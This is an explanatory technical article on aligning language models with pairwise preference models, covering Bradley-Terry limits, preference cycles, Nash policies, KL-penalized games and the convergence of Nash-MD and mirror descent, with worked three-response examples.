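# Learning from pairwise preference models: training a language model or selecting among its responses

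## Pairwise preferences and the game they define

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two possible responses, and returns the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. Developers use these models to steer large language models toward answers people like. The more common technique uses human judgments to give each response a score, then steers the language model toward high-scoring responses. A pairwise preference model has no score to maximize, so developers need another definition of a good answer. They can get one from game theory by treating two language models as players who compete to give the preferred response. An equilibrium of this game is a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Developers can train a language model toward that equilibrium, or they can leave the model unchanged, sample a few responses to each prompt, and compute the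 equilibrium among those responses.

### Prompts, policies and scores

A language model receives a text prompt x and writes a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in y is the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). For our purposes, the model is this rule π, which researchers call a policy.

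Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order of training in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Pre-training fits the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with expert-written answers. The resulting model, not yet trained on preferences, is the reference policy, written μ here. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, the other is "Just say you were busy", and an annotator marks the first as better. A preference dataset is a long list of such triples of prompt, winner and loser.

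The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the list in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives each response one number, so that winners tend to outscore losers. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left unchecked this drags the policy away from the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from μ. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

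KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π piles probability onto responses that μ considers rare. With a penalty weight β, the policy that maximizes average score minus β times the divergence has a closed form: π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

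Best-of-N uses the same reward model but skips the second step. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that methods of this type change no parameters, so they also work on models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. The drawback is that every answer requires N generations.

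### The preference function and the one-number assumption

Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a response to x. This is the definition that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from, and they ask only one thing of it, antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1.

Whoever doesn't prefer the first response prefers the second, and a response against a copy of itself scores one half.

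A reward model asks for a good deal more. It normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference of scores into a probability. One way to derive the formula is to assume that each response has a fixed worth, which a judge perceives with some random noise added. If the noise is independent for each response and follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that y beats y′ equals the difference of their scores, so a gap of log 2 means odds of two to one, or a probability of 67%.

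That reading also shows why one score per response cannot represent a cycle. Suppose most people prefer y1 to y2, most prefer y2 to y3, and most prefer y3 to y1. To match these preferences, all three log-odds would have to be positive. Under Bradley-Terry they are r(y1) − r(y2), r(y2) − r(y3) and r(y3) − r(y1), which always add up to zero, so the model must get at least one of the three preferences wrong.

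Bradley-Terry also rules out some preferences that contain no cycles. If y1 beats y2 with odds of two to one and y2 beats y3 with the same odds, then under Bradley-Terry y1 must beat y3 with odds of four to one, or 80% of the time. A population that prefers y1 to y3 only 70% of the time still ranks the three responses consistently, but the model can't represent its preferences. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, note that most statistical models of paired comparison, including Bradley-Terry and the older Thurstone model, assume an unobserved global ranking that also restricts the probabilities in a similar way.

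Averaging preferences across annotators can produce a cycle even when each annotator has a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. The first ranks y3 above y1 above y2, the second ranks y2 above y3 above y1, and the third ranks y1 above y2 above y3. The first and third people prefer y1 to y2, the second and third prefer y2 to y3, and the first and second prefer y3 to y1, so the majority preference is cyclic. This result doesn't depend on whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, which psychologists have long disputed. How often such cycles occur in real preference data is a separate, empirical question.

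Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to such data. If every response has its own free score and comparisons are unlimited, setting the derivative of the training loss to zero shows that each response's average win probability under the fitted model must equal its actual average win probability, over the mix of responses in the data. Since a response's fitted average rises with its own score, the scores rank responses by how often they win on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this ranking with the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, so a response's average win probability is its Borda score. The fitted model matches these averages but may get the win probabilities for individual pairs wrong.

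### Building a preference model

To preserve the result of each comparison, a developer needs a model whose output depends on the pair. The most direct design is a network that takes both responses as input at once. Hosseini and colleagues use two such models, PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, and LLaMA3-PM, with 8 billion. For PairRM, developers join the prompt and both responses into a single input and train a classifier on top of the network to predict which response won. This design does not enforce a ranking, so it can represent a cycle.

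Prompting a language model is a simpler way to get pairwise preferences. For summaries, Munos and colleagues use a template that introduces the model as an expert rater, shows it a text and two summaries, and asks for a 1 or a 2. They then use the logit of one chosen output token as the log-odds. The model gives usable comparisons before any human data is collected, and supervised training on human comparisons can refine it later.

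Both designs share a flaw that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*: the order of the two responses affects the verdict. A language model processes text from left to right, so it treats the first and second responses differently, and the probabilities for the two orders need not sum to one. Shuffling the order during training helps, but Zhang and colleagues still describe the output as highly asymmetric. Hosseini and colleagues enforce antisymmetry by querying each pair in one order and setting the probability for the other order to one minus the result. This makes the game below well defined but leaves any bias toward the first position in place. Averaging both orders would cancel that bias but require twice as many queries.

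The third design gets antisymmetry by construction. Zhang and colleagues call it the General Preference Model. A network reads each response by itself, together with the prompt, and returns a vector where a reward model would return a number. In the smallest version the vector has two coordinates, (a, b), and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

Swapping i and j flips the sign of s(i, j), so the two probabilities always sum to one. Mathematicians call such an expression a skew-symmetric bilinear form, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use for preferences back to classical utility theory, where it also served to allow cycles. If b is the same constant for every response, the formula reduces to a multiple of a_i − a_j, which is Bradley-Terry. If instead each vector has length one, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle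 from the first vector to the second. Three such vectors placed 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, a probability of 70%, even though the network computed each vector separately.

Larger versions add up the results from several such pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, the form can reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds over a finite set of responses, but no fixed number is enough for every table. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a plausible pattern that causes trouble: people may well disagree in a circle about three mediocre answers and all prefer a fourth. Two dimensions cannot represent this, because an arrow beats only arrows within the half-turn ahead of it, and arrows that all lie within a half-turn have an ordinary ranking, so they cannot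 form a cycle. More dimensions can represent some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, some cycle rules out a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score difference to the vector term, so that separate parts of the formula represent general quality and circular disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four sets of artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. In one set, good instruction-following beats honesty, honesty beats truthfulness and truthfulness beats instruction-following. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons in every set, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking of three responses can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no scalar score could have passed 67% on complete cycles. This makes the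 paper's comparison of the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing slightly unfair. Because the test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, the experiment is good evidence that the vectors can represent a cycle, but weaker evidence that they would predict one on an unfamiliar prompt. On RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference prediction, the vector model's best setting beat the scalar one by 7.4 percentage points when both started from a 2-billion-parameter network (82.3% against 74.9%), but by only 1.3 points with 8 billion.

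The designs differ more in compute than in accuracy. To compare every pair of K responses, a network that reads pairs must run K(K − 1)/2 times. The vector model runs K times, once per response, and the remaining arithmetic on short vectors takes almost no compute.

| Design | What one call reads | Calls for K responses | Calls for K = 64 | Can represent a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | one response | K | 64 | no |
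| PairRM, LLaMA3-PM | two responses | K(K − 1)/2 | 2,016 | yes |
| Prompted language model | two responses | K(K − 1)/2 | 2,016 | yes |
| General Preference Model | one response | K | 64 | yes |

### The game between two policies

With a preference function in hand, one policy can compete with another. Draw y from π and y′ from π′, and average the result:

P(π ≻ π′ | x) = Σ Σ π(y | x) · π′(y′ | x) · P(y ≻ y′ | x).

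Munos and colleagues treat this as a game. One player picks π and earns P(π ≻ π′), the other picks π′ and earns the remainder, and the two payoffs always sum to one. The policy they look for is

π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ),

the policy that does best against its own worst opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the game treats the two players identically, neither can secure more than one half, and so π* wins at least half the time against every policy whatsoever. This is the Nash policy. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

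Voting theorists call the Nash policy a maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If one response beats every other head-to-head, it is a Condorcet winner, and the policy always returns it. If there is no such winner because majority preferences form a cycle, the policy spreads its probability over several responses, as a sensible rock-paper-scissors player mixes all three moves. There is usually only one Nash policy, but exact ties can produce several.

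A policy that falls short of equilibrium falls short by a measurable amount. Hosseini and colleagues use the duality gap, the best win probability any opponent achieves against π minus the worst win probability π itself can suffer. By antisymmetry the second quantity is one minus the first, so the gap reduces to

gap(π) = 2 · max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − 1.

The gap is zero for a Nash policy and one for a policy that some opponent always beats. An opponent's win probability is an average over the responses it might give, so no mixture does better than its best single response, and checking single responses is enough. This is easy for a handful of sampled responses, but a language model has too many possible responses to check them all, and testing particular opponents gives only a lower bound on the gap. Papers can also differ by a factor of two in how they define the gap. *Provably Efficient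 Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one half minus the worst-case win rate, which is half as large for the same policy.

### Three responses, worked through

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between a score and an equilibrium with a population of three types. Each type cares about one comparison and is indifferent on the other two. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each. Take ε = 0.1, so the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. Counting indifference as a coin toss gives

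- P(y2 ≻ y1) = 0.617
- P(y1 ≻ y3) = 0.692
- P(y3 ≻ y2) = 0.692

and the majority runs in a circle. Averaged over its two rivals, y1 wins 53.75% of the time, y3 wins 50% and y2 wins 46.25%. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of all three responses therefore ranks y1 first. A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty always answers y1, and so does Best-of-N whenever y1 turns up among the samples. But an opponent that always answers y2 beats it 61.7% of the time, for a duality gap of 0.233.

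In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin over one half in the contest between the other two. The margins are 0.192 between y2 and y3, 0.192 between y1 and y3, and 0.117 between y1 and y2. Dividing each by their sum, one half, gives the Nash policy (0.383, 0.383, 0.233). The table provides a check on this result. Each cell is the Nash policy's probability of choosing the column's response, multiplied by the probability that the row's response beats it.

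| | against y1 (0.383) | against y2 (0.383) | against y3 (0.233) | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.383 × 0.500 = 0.192 | 0.383 × 0.383 = 0.147 | 0.233 × 0.692 = 0.161 | 0.500 |
| y2 | 0.383 × 0.617 = 0.236 | 0.383 × 0.500 = 0.192 | 0.233 × 0.308 = 0.072 | 0.500 |
| y3 | 0.383 × 0.308 = 0.118 | 0.383 × 0.692 = 0.265 | 0.233 × 0.500 = 0.117 | 0.500 |

Every response wins exactly half the time, so no mixture of them can do better, and the gap is zero.

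One of the two conclusions Munos and colleagues draw is that the Nash policy is more stable than the reward-maximizing policy. When ε goes from just above zero to just below, a tiny change in the makeup of the population, the reward-maximizing policy jumps from always y1 to always y2, while the Nash policy barely moves. This seems right, and a Bradley-Terry fit is also sensitive to which responses the annotators happened to see. If y1 makes up 60% of the responses in the comparisons and the others 20% each, the average win rates (counting a response against its own copy as a tie) become 51.5% for y1 and 53.2% for y2, so the reward now favors y2 even though people's preferences haven't changed. An ideal preference model doesn't depend on the sampling in this way, because P(y2 ≻ y1) is the same however often the pair is compared, though a model learned from finite data will be less accurate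 on pairs that are rare in its training data.

The Nash policy also reflects the diversity of the population better, but only in the loose sense that it gives each type's favored response a substantial share. These shares aren't proportional to support. The 38.3% of people who favor y3 see it 23.3% of the time, and the 23.3% who favor y2 see it 38.3% of the time. The equilibrium condition ensures only that no other policy beats the Nash policy, so proportional representation would have to be a separate requirement.

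### Adding a penalty for distance

In practice researchers rarely aim a language model at the bare equilibrium. A preference model is most trustworthy on the kind of response it learned from, typically text from the reference policy, and the reference policy may also be the one that developers know to be safe. Munos and colleagues therefore charge both players for straying:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

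where τ sets the price. The first player loses by its own distance from μ and gains by its opponent's, so the game stays symmetric and its value stays one half.

The penalty also makes the target unique. In the unpenalized game, if everyone is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium. With τ above zero, each player has a single best reply to any opponent, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularized Nash policy, which is the best reply to itself. The best reply to an opponent π′ is the policy with π(y) proportional to μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π′)/τ ), which is the formula from reward training with the win probability in place of the score.

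In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy μ gives each response probability 1/3 and τ is 0.1. The numerical solution is roughly (0.403, 0.313, 0.284). This is only loosely between the reference policy and the unpenalized equilibrium, because y1 has a higher probability than in either. The solution's duality gap in the original game is about 0.036, compared with 0.05 for the reference policy. As τ shrinks, the solution approaches the unpenalized equilibrium, (0.383, 0.383, 0.233), and as τ grows, it returns to equal thirds. For any positive τ, the solution gives no probability to responses that μ never produces, because the penalty for doing so is infinite.

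Restricting a policy also makes a high average score and a high chance of winning different goals, even when preferences have no cycles and a single score describes everyone's preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. They require any policy to give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2, as a stand-in for a strong penalty. Answering y1 two-thirds of the time and y2 one-third gives an average score of 0.73, and always answering y3 gives 0.69, so reward training produces the mixture. Yet people narrowly prefer y3 to the mixture, 50 times in 99.

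## The case for training: mirror descent toward a Nash policy

Munos and colleagues use examples like these to argue for training. A preference model needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can learn whatever pattern the comparisons contain. They also expect it to depend less than a reward model does on which policy wrote the responses that annotators compared. They argue that its Nash policy changes gradually as the population changes, whereas a reward-maximizing policy can change abruptly. They introduce an algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the Nash policy and prove that the algorithm converges.

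### Learning without a ranking

Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption may not improve accuracy much on ordinary data. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On held-out comparisons, the preference model peaked at about 78% agreement with the human ratings and the reward model at about 76%.

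Their better argument is that policies can beat each other in a cycle even when everyone ranks the responses the same way. Suppose nine responses are numbered 1 to 9 and everyone prefers the higher number. Policy A picks 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and policy C with 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A developer who kept replacing the current model with one that beats it could go from C to B to A and back to C. The Nash policy always answers 9, and none of the three policies beats it.

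### Does a preference model depend less on its data?

In the three-response example, the fitted reward switched from favoring y1 to favoring y2 when y1 became more common in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, some change in the mix of responses changes the fitted score differences. A perfectly fitted preference model's predictions don't depend on the mix. By this argument, developers who train in rounds and collect new comparisons from each new policy must relearn a reward model every round, but they can keep a preference model and add to it.

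The argument compares a reward model that cannot fit the preferences with a preference model that can. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) splits the Bradley-Terry training loss into a constant and a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces every win probability, all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't matter. A reward model then depends no more on the data mix than a preference model does, provided the data connect all the responses. If no set of scores fits, which pairs the reward model gets wrong depends on the weights.

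That algebra isn't specific to scores. A preference network trained on the same kind of loss also minimizes a weighted average of errors, so if it can't fit every pair, its errors depend on the mix too. The claim holds only to the extent that a preference network is more flexible and so has a better chance of fitting. Using synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues measured how much a bad fit increases error. With 131,072 comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model's predicted win probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the true preferences fit the model, and by 6.6 points when they didn't.

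With limited data, the extra flexibility of a general preference model has a drawback, because there is more to estimate. Sixty-four responses have 64 scores but 2,016 separate win probabilities. If annotators never compared y1 with y3, a Bradley-Terry model can still infer the win probability from comparisons of each with y2, while a table with a separate entry for every pair contains no information about this one. A preference network can generalize from similar text, but how well is an empirical question. The Bradley-Terry inference can also be fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which two models both learn that k beats j with probability 0.02, but one learns that i beats k with probability 0.9999 and the other learns 0.9801. The first then infers that i beats j 99.5% of the time, and the second infers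 50.1%.

Real data also show how much the source of the comparisons can matter. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for a dataset that emphasizes safety to 82.2% for UltraFeedback's own training data. They didn't train preference models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those would have lost less accuracy. Munos and colleagues trained and evaluated both kinds of model on summaries from the same dataset. They acknowledge that a learned preference model may depend on the data, and they describe its lower sensitivity as a general expectation, which seems appropriate.

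### When the Nash policy moves smoothly

The smoothness argument also depends on the preferences forming a cycle, as they do in the three-response example. With two responses, the Nash policy always returns the one that the majority prefers, so when support for y1 falls from 51% to 49%, it switches from always returning y1 to always returning y2, as a reward-maximizing policy does. A KL penalty removes this jump for both methods. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularized Nash policy's probability of returning y1 falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. In the three-response example, when ε goes from 0.01 to −0.01, reward training with a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers the probability of y1 from 36.7% to 30.1%, while the unpenalized Nash policy lowers it only from 33.8% to 32.8%. The Nash policy is still steadier in that example, but developers who train with a penalty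 would not see the abrupt switch anyway.

### Mirror descent from the beginning

Suppose for a moment that the opponent never changes. Each response y then has a fixed win probability g(y), and we want to move probability toward responses with a high g. We could add a multiple of g(y) to each probability, as in ordinary gradient ascent, but the results wouldn't sum to one, and after a correction some could be negative. Mirror descent (strictly, mirror ascent, since we are maximizing) instead chooses the next policy as

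π_{t+1} = arg max over π of [ η · Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π, π_t) ].

The sum is the new policy's chance of winning, the KL term charges it for moving away from the current policy π_t, and the step size η sets how much winning counts against moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · g(y) ),

where ∝ means "proportional to": we compute the right side for every response and divide by the total. Take two responses with probability 0.5 each and win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With η = 1 we multiply by e^0.6 = 1.82 and e^0.4 = 1.49, and after division the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. They stay positive and sum to one automatically. On the logarithmic scale the update is plain addition, η · g(y) added to log π_t(y). The "mirror" is this change of scale: the algorithm converts probabilities to logarithms, takes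 its step there, and converts back.

Against a fixed opponent, repeated updates converge on the best response. In self-play the opponent is the learner's own current policy, so g changes with every update. When the policy leans toward rock, paper does better, but by the time the policy has moved to paper, scissors is better. With no penalty, mirror descent in self-play spirals away from the equilibrium, and smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. In the three-response game with η = 1, one circuit near the equilibrium takes about 68 updates and ends about a third farther from the equilibrium than it began.

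The classical remedy is to average past policies. Online mirror descent, the general form of the method for payoffs that change at every step, guarantees that with a suitable step size, regret per update shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. Regret is how much worse the sequence of policies did than the best fixed policy would have done. In a game like this one, the average of all past policies therefore approaches equilibrium even while the current policy circles it. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the player finds the best response to an equal mixture of all past policies at each iteration, and that mixture converges.

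For a language model, playing the average policy means picking a past version at random for each answer, so the developer has to store every version. Averaging the networks' parameters takes far less memory, but the resulting network doesn't generally produce the averaged probabilities. Munos and colleagues therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Nash-MD gets this from the penalty, but *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) reports that optimistic updates, which anticipate the opponent's next move, can also achieve it without one.

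### Nash-MD, one update at a time

The target is the regularized Nash policy, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in economics of players who usually, but not always, choose the better option. Each update of Nash-MD begins by mixing the current policy with the reference policy μ:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

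This is a geometric mixture, which averages the two policies' log-probabilities. If ητ is one half, a response with probability 0.4 under one policy and 0.1 under the other gets a weight of √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 before normalization. A response with zero probability under only one policy gets zero probability in the mixture, whereas an ordinary average would give it a positive probability.

The algorithm then finds each response's win probability against the mixture, P(y ≻ m_t), and takes a mirror descent step that starts from the mixture:

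π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m_t) ).

In logarithms, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ m_t).

Each update moves the policy a fraction ητ of the way back to the reference policy, then shifts it toward responses that win. The first step implements the KL penalty.

Online mirror descent on the penalized game has the same pull and the same starting point. It differs only in using P(y ≻ π_t), the win probability against the current policy, where Nash-MD uses P(y ≻ m_t). Munos and colleagues chose the mixture m_t as the opponent because it makes their convergence proof work.

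### The convergence theorem

Write D_t for KL(π*, π_t), the divergence between the regularized Nash policy π* and the policy after t updates. Munos and colleagues prove that at every update

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t τ) · D_t + 2η_t².

The first term shrinks the remaining distance and the second is an error from taking a finite step. The proof combines two inequalities. The definition of the mixture gives

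KL(π*, m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + ητ · KL(π*, μ) − ητ · KL(m_t, μ),

and a standard bound on mirror descent steps gives

D_{t+1} ≤ KL(π*, m_t) + η · [ P(m_t ≻ m_t) − P(π* ≻ m_t) ] + 2η².

Any policy beats itself half the time, so P(m_t ≻ m_t) is 1/2. Substituting the first inequality into the second leaves (1 − ητ) · D_t + 2η² plus η times

1/2 − [ P(π* ≻ m_t) − τ · KL(π*, μ) + τ · KL(m_t, μ) ].

The square bracket is the payoff of π* against m_t in the penalized game. Since π* is that game's equilibrium, its payoff is at least 1/2 against any policy, so the whole expression is zero or negative and we can drop it. This step works only if the opponent is m_t, because the penalty from the first inequality is for m_t. If the opponent were π_t, the bracket would combine a penalty for m_t with a win probability against π_t, which is not a payoff in the game.

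With a constant step size, the recursion only guarantees that D eventually falls to about 2η/τ. The step size therefore has to shrink, and Munos and colleagues use η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)). Suppose that D_t is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)). The recursion then gives

D_{t+1} ≤ ( 1 − 2/(t + 2) ) · 8/(τ²(t + 1)) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²) ≤ 8/(τ²(t + 2)),

which is the same bound one step later. By induction, after T updates,

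KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² (T + 1) ).

For τ = 0.1 the right side is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates. Even then, the probability of some set of responses could differ from its equilibrium value by up to 22 percentage points. The bound is also uninformative early in training. In the penalized game π* earns at least 1/2 against the reference policy μ, so KL(π*, μ) is at most 1/(2τ), or 5 when τ is 0.1. Training that starts from μ therefore begins with a divergence of at most 5, and the bound doesn't fall below 5 until about update 160.

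### Whether the mixture is necessary

Munos and colleagues knew of one last-iterate guarantee for online mirror descent on the penalized game, but the convergence rate it gave depended on the smallest nonzero probability in μ. That probability is tiny for a language model because the model can produce an enormous number of responses. Their own bound does not depend on it, which was an advantage in 2024.

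It is less of one now. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that online mirror descent with a small constant step satisfies

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t,

with no leftover error and no dependence on the smallest probability. The proof uses antisymmetry to cancel most of the difference between playing the current policy and playing the equilibrium, then covers the remainder with the penalty. By its inequalities the step size can be as large as 4τ/(1 + 4τ²), and the distance then shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + 4τ²) at each update. For τ = 0.1 the step size is 0.385 and the factor is 0.96. Going from the starting bound of 5 down to 0.1 takes about 100 updates, compared with 8,000 for the Nash-MD theorem.

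Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, reach the same worst-case factor for a variant in which the opponent first plays its penalized best reply to the current policy. Their guarantee improves when a single score nearly explains people's preferences, because the speed depends only on the part that no score can express. But the developer has to estimate the size of that part to choose the step.

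So the mixture opponent allows a short proof, but last-iterate convergence doesn't require it. This helps the case for training, since the simpler algorithm has the stronger guarantee.

### Several updates on three responses

In the three-response example, the initial policy and μ are both uniform, τ = 0.1 and η is constant at 1, so the first mixture is also uniform. Against it, y1 wins 52.5% of the time, y2 wins 47.5% and y3 wins 50%. Multiplying each probability of 1/3 by e^0.525, e^0.475 and e^0.5 respectively and dividing by the total gives the next policy, (0.342, 0.325, 0.333).

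For the second update, the mixture is proportional to π^0.9, which gives (0.341, 0.326, 0.333). y3 loses to y1 and beats y2, and y1 is now more common than y2, so y3 wins slightly less than half the time and its probability starts to fall. Further updates give the following.

| Updates | y1 | y2 | y3 | KL divergence from the regularized Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0114 |
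| 1 | 0.342 | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.0093 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.332 | 0.0077 |
| 5 | 0.371 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0.413 | 0.299 | 0.288 | 0.0005 |
| limit | 0.407 | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.0001 |
| regularized Nash policy | 0.403 | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0 |

The policy follows a curved path. The probability of y2 falls until about the tenth update and then recovers, while the probability of y1 rises past its final value and then falls back. The policy still circles, as it does in self-play without a penalty, but the pull toward μ makes each circuit smaller.

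Nash-MD settles slightly away from the regularized Nash policy. Where it settles, the penalty balances win probabilities against the mixture, whereas at the regularized Nash policy the penalty balances win probabilities against that policy itself. As η shrinks, the mixture approaches the current policy and the error disappears, which is another reason the theorem uses shrinking steps. Online mirror descent with the same η takes an identical first step but settles exactly on the regularized Nash policy, (0.403, 0.313, 0.284).

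The theorem's own schedule starts quite differently. With τ = 0.1, the first step size is 10, which makes the mixture equal to μ and moves the policy directly to its penalized best reply, (0.419, 0.254, 0.327). After five updates the divergence is about 0.002, while the theorem guarantees only that it is below 133. This problem is easy, with three responses and modest margins, so the result doesn't show how fast Nash-MD would be on a hard one, but the figure of 8,000 updates is clearly a worst case.

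The first update uses only average win rates, so it moves toward the ranking that a reward model would have learned from the same uniform data. The cycle has an effect only from the second update onward. Koriyama and Liang prove a version of this for a more aggressive procedure that moves all the way to the penalized best reply at each update. They find that two of these updates capture the main effect of the cyclic part of the preferences when that part is small, and they suggest that developers who find each round of training expensive might stop after two.

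That advice wouldn't suit the three-response example, where the cycle is strong. At τ = 0.1, jumping to the best reply each time eventually converges, but near the equilibrium each jump removes only about 5% of the remaining distance. At τ = 0.05, it never converges. Penalizing distance from the last policy prevents this, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adds the same kind of penalty for the same reason when training image generators on a preference game.

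### What a neural network changes

All these guarantees assume a table with one adjustable probability for every response. Each update uses every response's exact win probability and changes every entry by exactly the right amount. Language model training instead estimates win probabilities from a few sampled responses. The model's parameters are also shared, so an update that raises the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others, including responses to unrelated prompts. The proof covers many prompts at once only because a table allows a separate policy for each prompt.

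Computing the mixture exactly is difficult because normalizing it requires a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time, which produces a different policy. Suppose that both models begin a response with A or B, 50% each. After A, they agree completely on how to continue. After B, there are two possible continuations, and the current model gives the first 99% while the reference model gives the second 99%. An equal token-by-token mixture starts with A half the time, but the true mixture starts with A 83% of the time because each continuation of B is unlikely under one of the models. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of this difference to future work, and Koriyama and Liang regard sampling from such mixtures as a serious practical difficulty.

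Online mirror descent avoids part of the problem because its opponent is the current policy, which is easy to sample. It needs the mixture only inside the KL penalty, which splits into a penalty for distance from μ and a penalty for distance from the current policy. A developer can estimate both from ordinary samples and their log-probabilities.

Nash-MD-PG, the neural version of Nash-MD, also replaces the full maximization at each update with a single gradient step, and it keeps the mixing weight constant instead of shrinking it on the theorem's schedule. Munos and colleagues describe it as inspired by the algorithm they analyzed, and the theorem does not bound how far it ends up from the equilibrium.

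## Training methods with faster or exact convergence

Nash-MD and penalized online mirror descent converge to the regularized Nash policy, which other policies can still beat in the original game. In the three-response example with τ = 0.1, the best opponent beats it 51.8% of the time. Removing the penalty makes the original game's Nash policy the target again, but plain self-play then spirals away from it. Several training methods proposed since 2024 address one or both problems.

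### What the penalty costs

The regularized Nash policy π* earns at least 1/2 against any opponent π′ in the penalized game. Rearranging that inequality bounds what the opponent can win in the original game:

P(π′ ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ · [ KL(π′, μ) − KL(π*, μ) ].

Only an opponent that strays farther from the reference policy μ than π* does can beat π* more than half the time. An opponent that always gives one response, to which μ assigns a probability of one in a million, has a divergence of 13.8 from μ. With τ = 0.01, it could win up to 63.8% of the time under the bound. Most complete responses are far less likely than one in a million, and for those the bound soon exceeds 100% and no longer limits the win rate. A developer who doesn't trust the preference model on such unusual text loses little by keeping the penalty.

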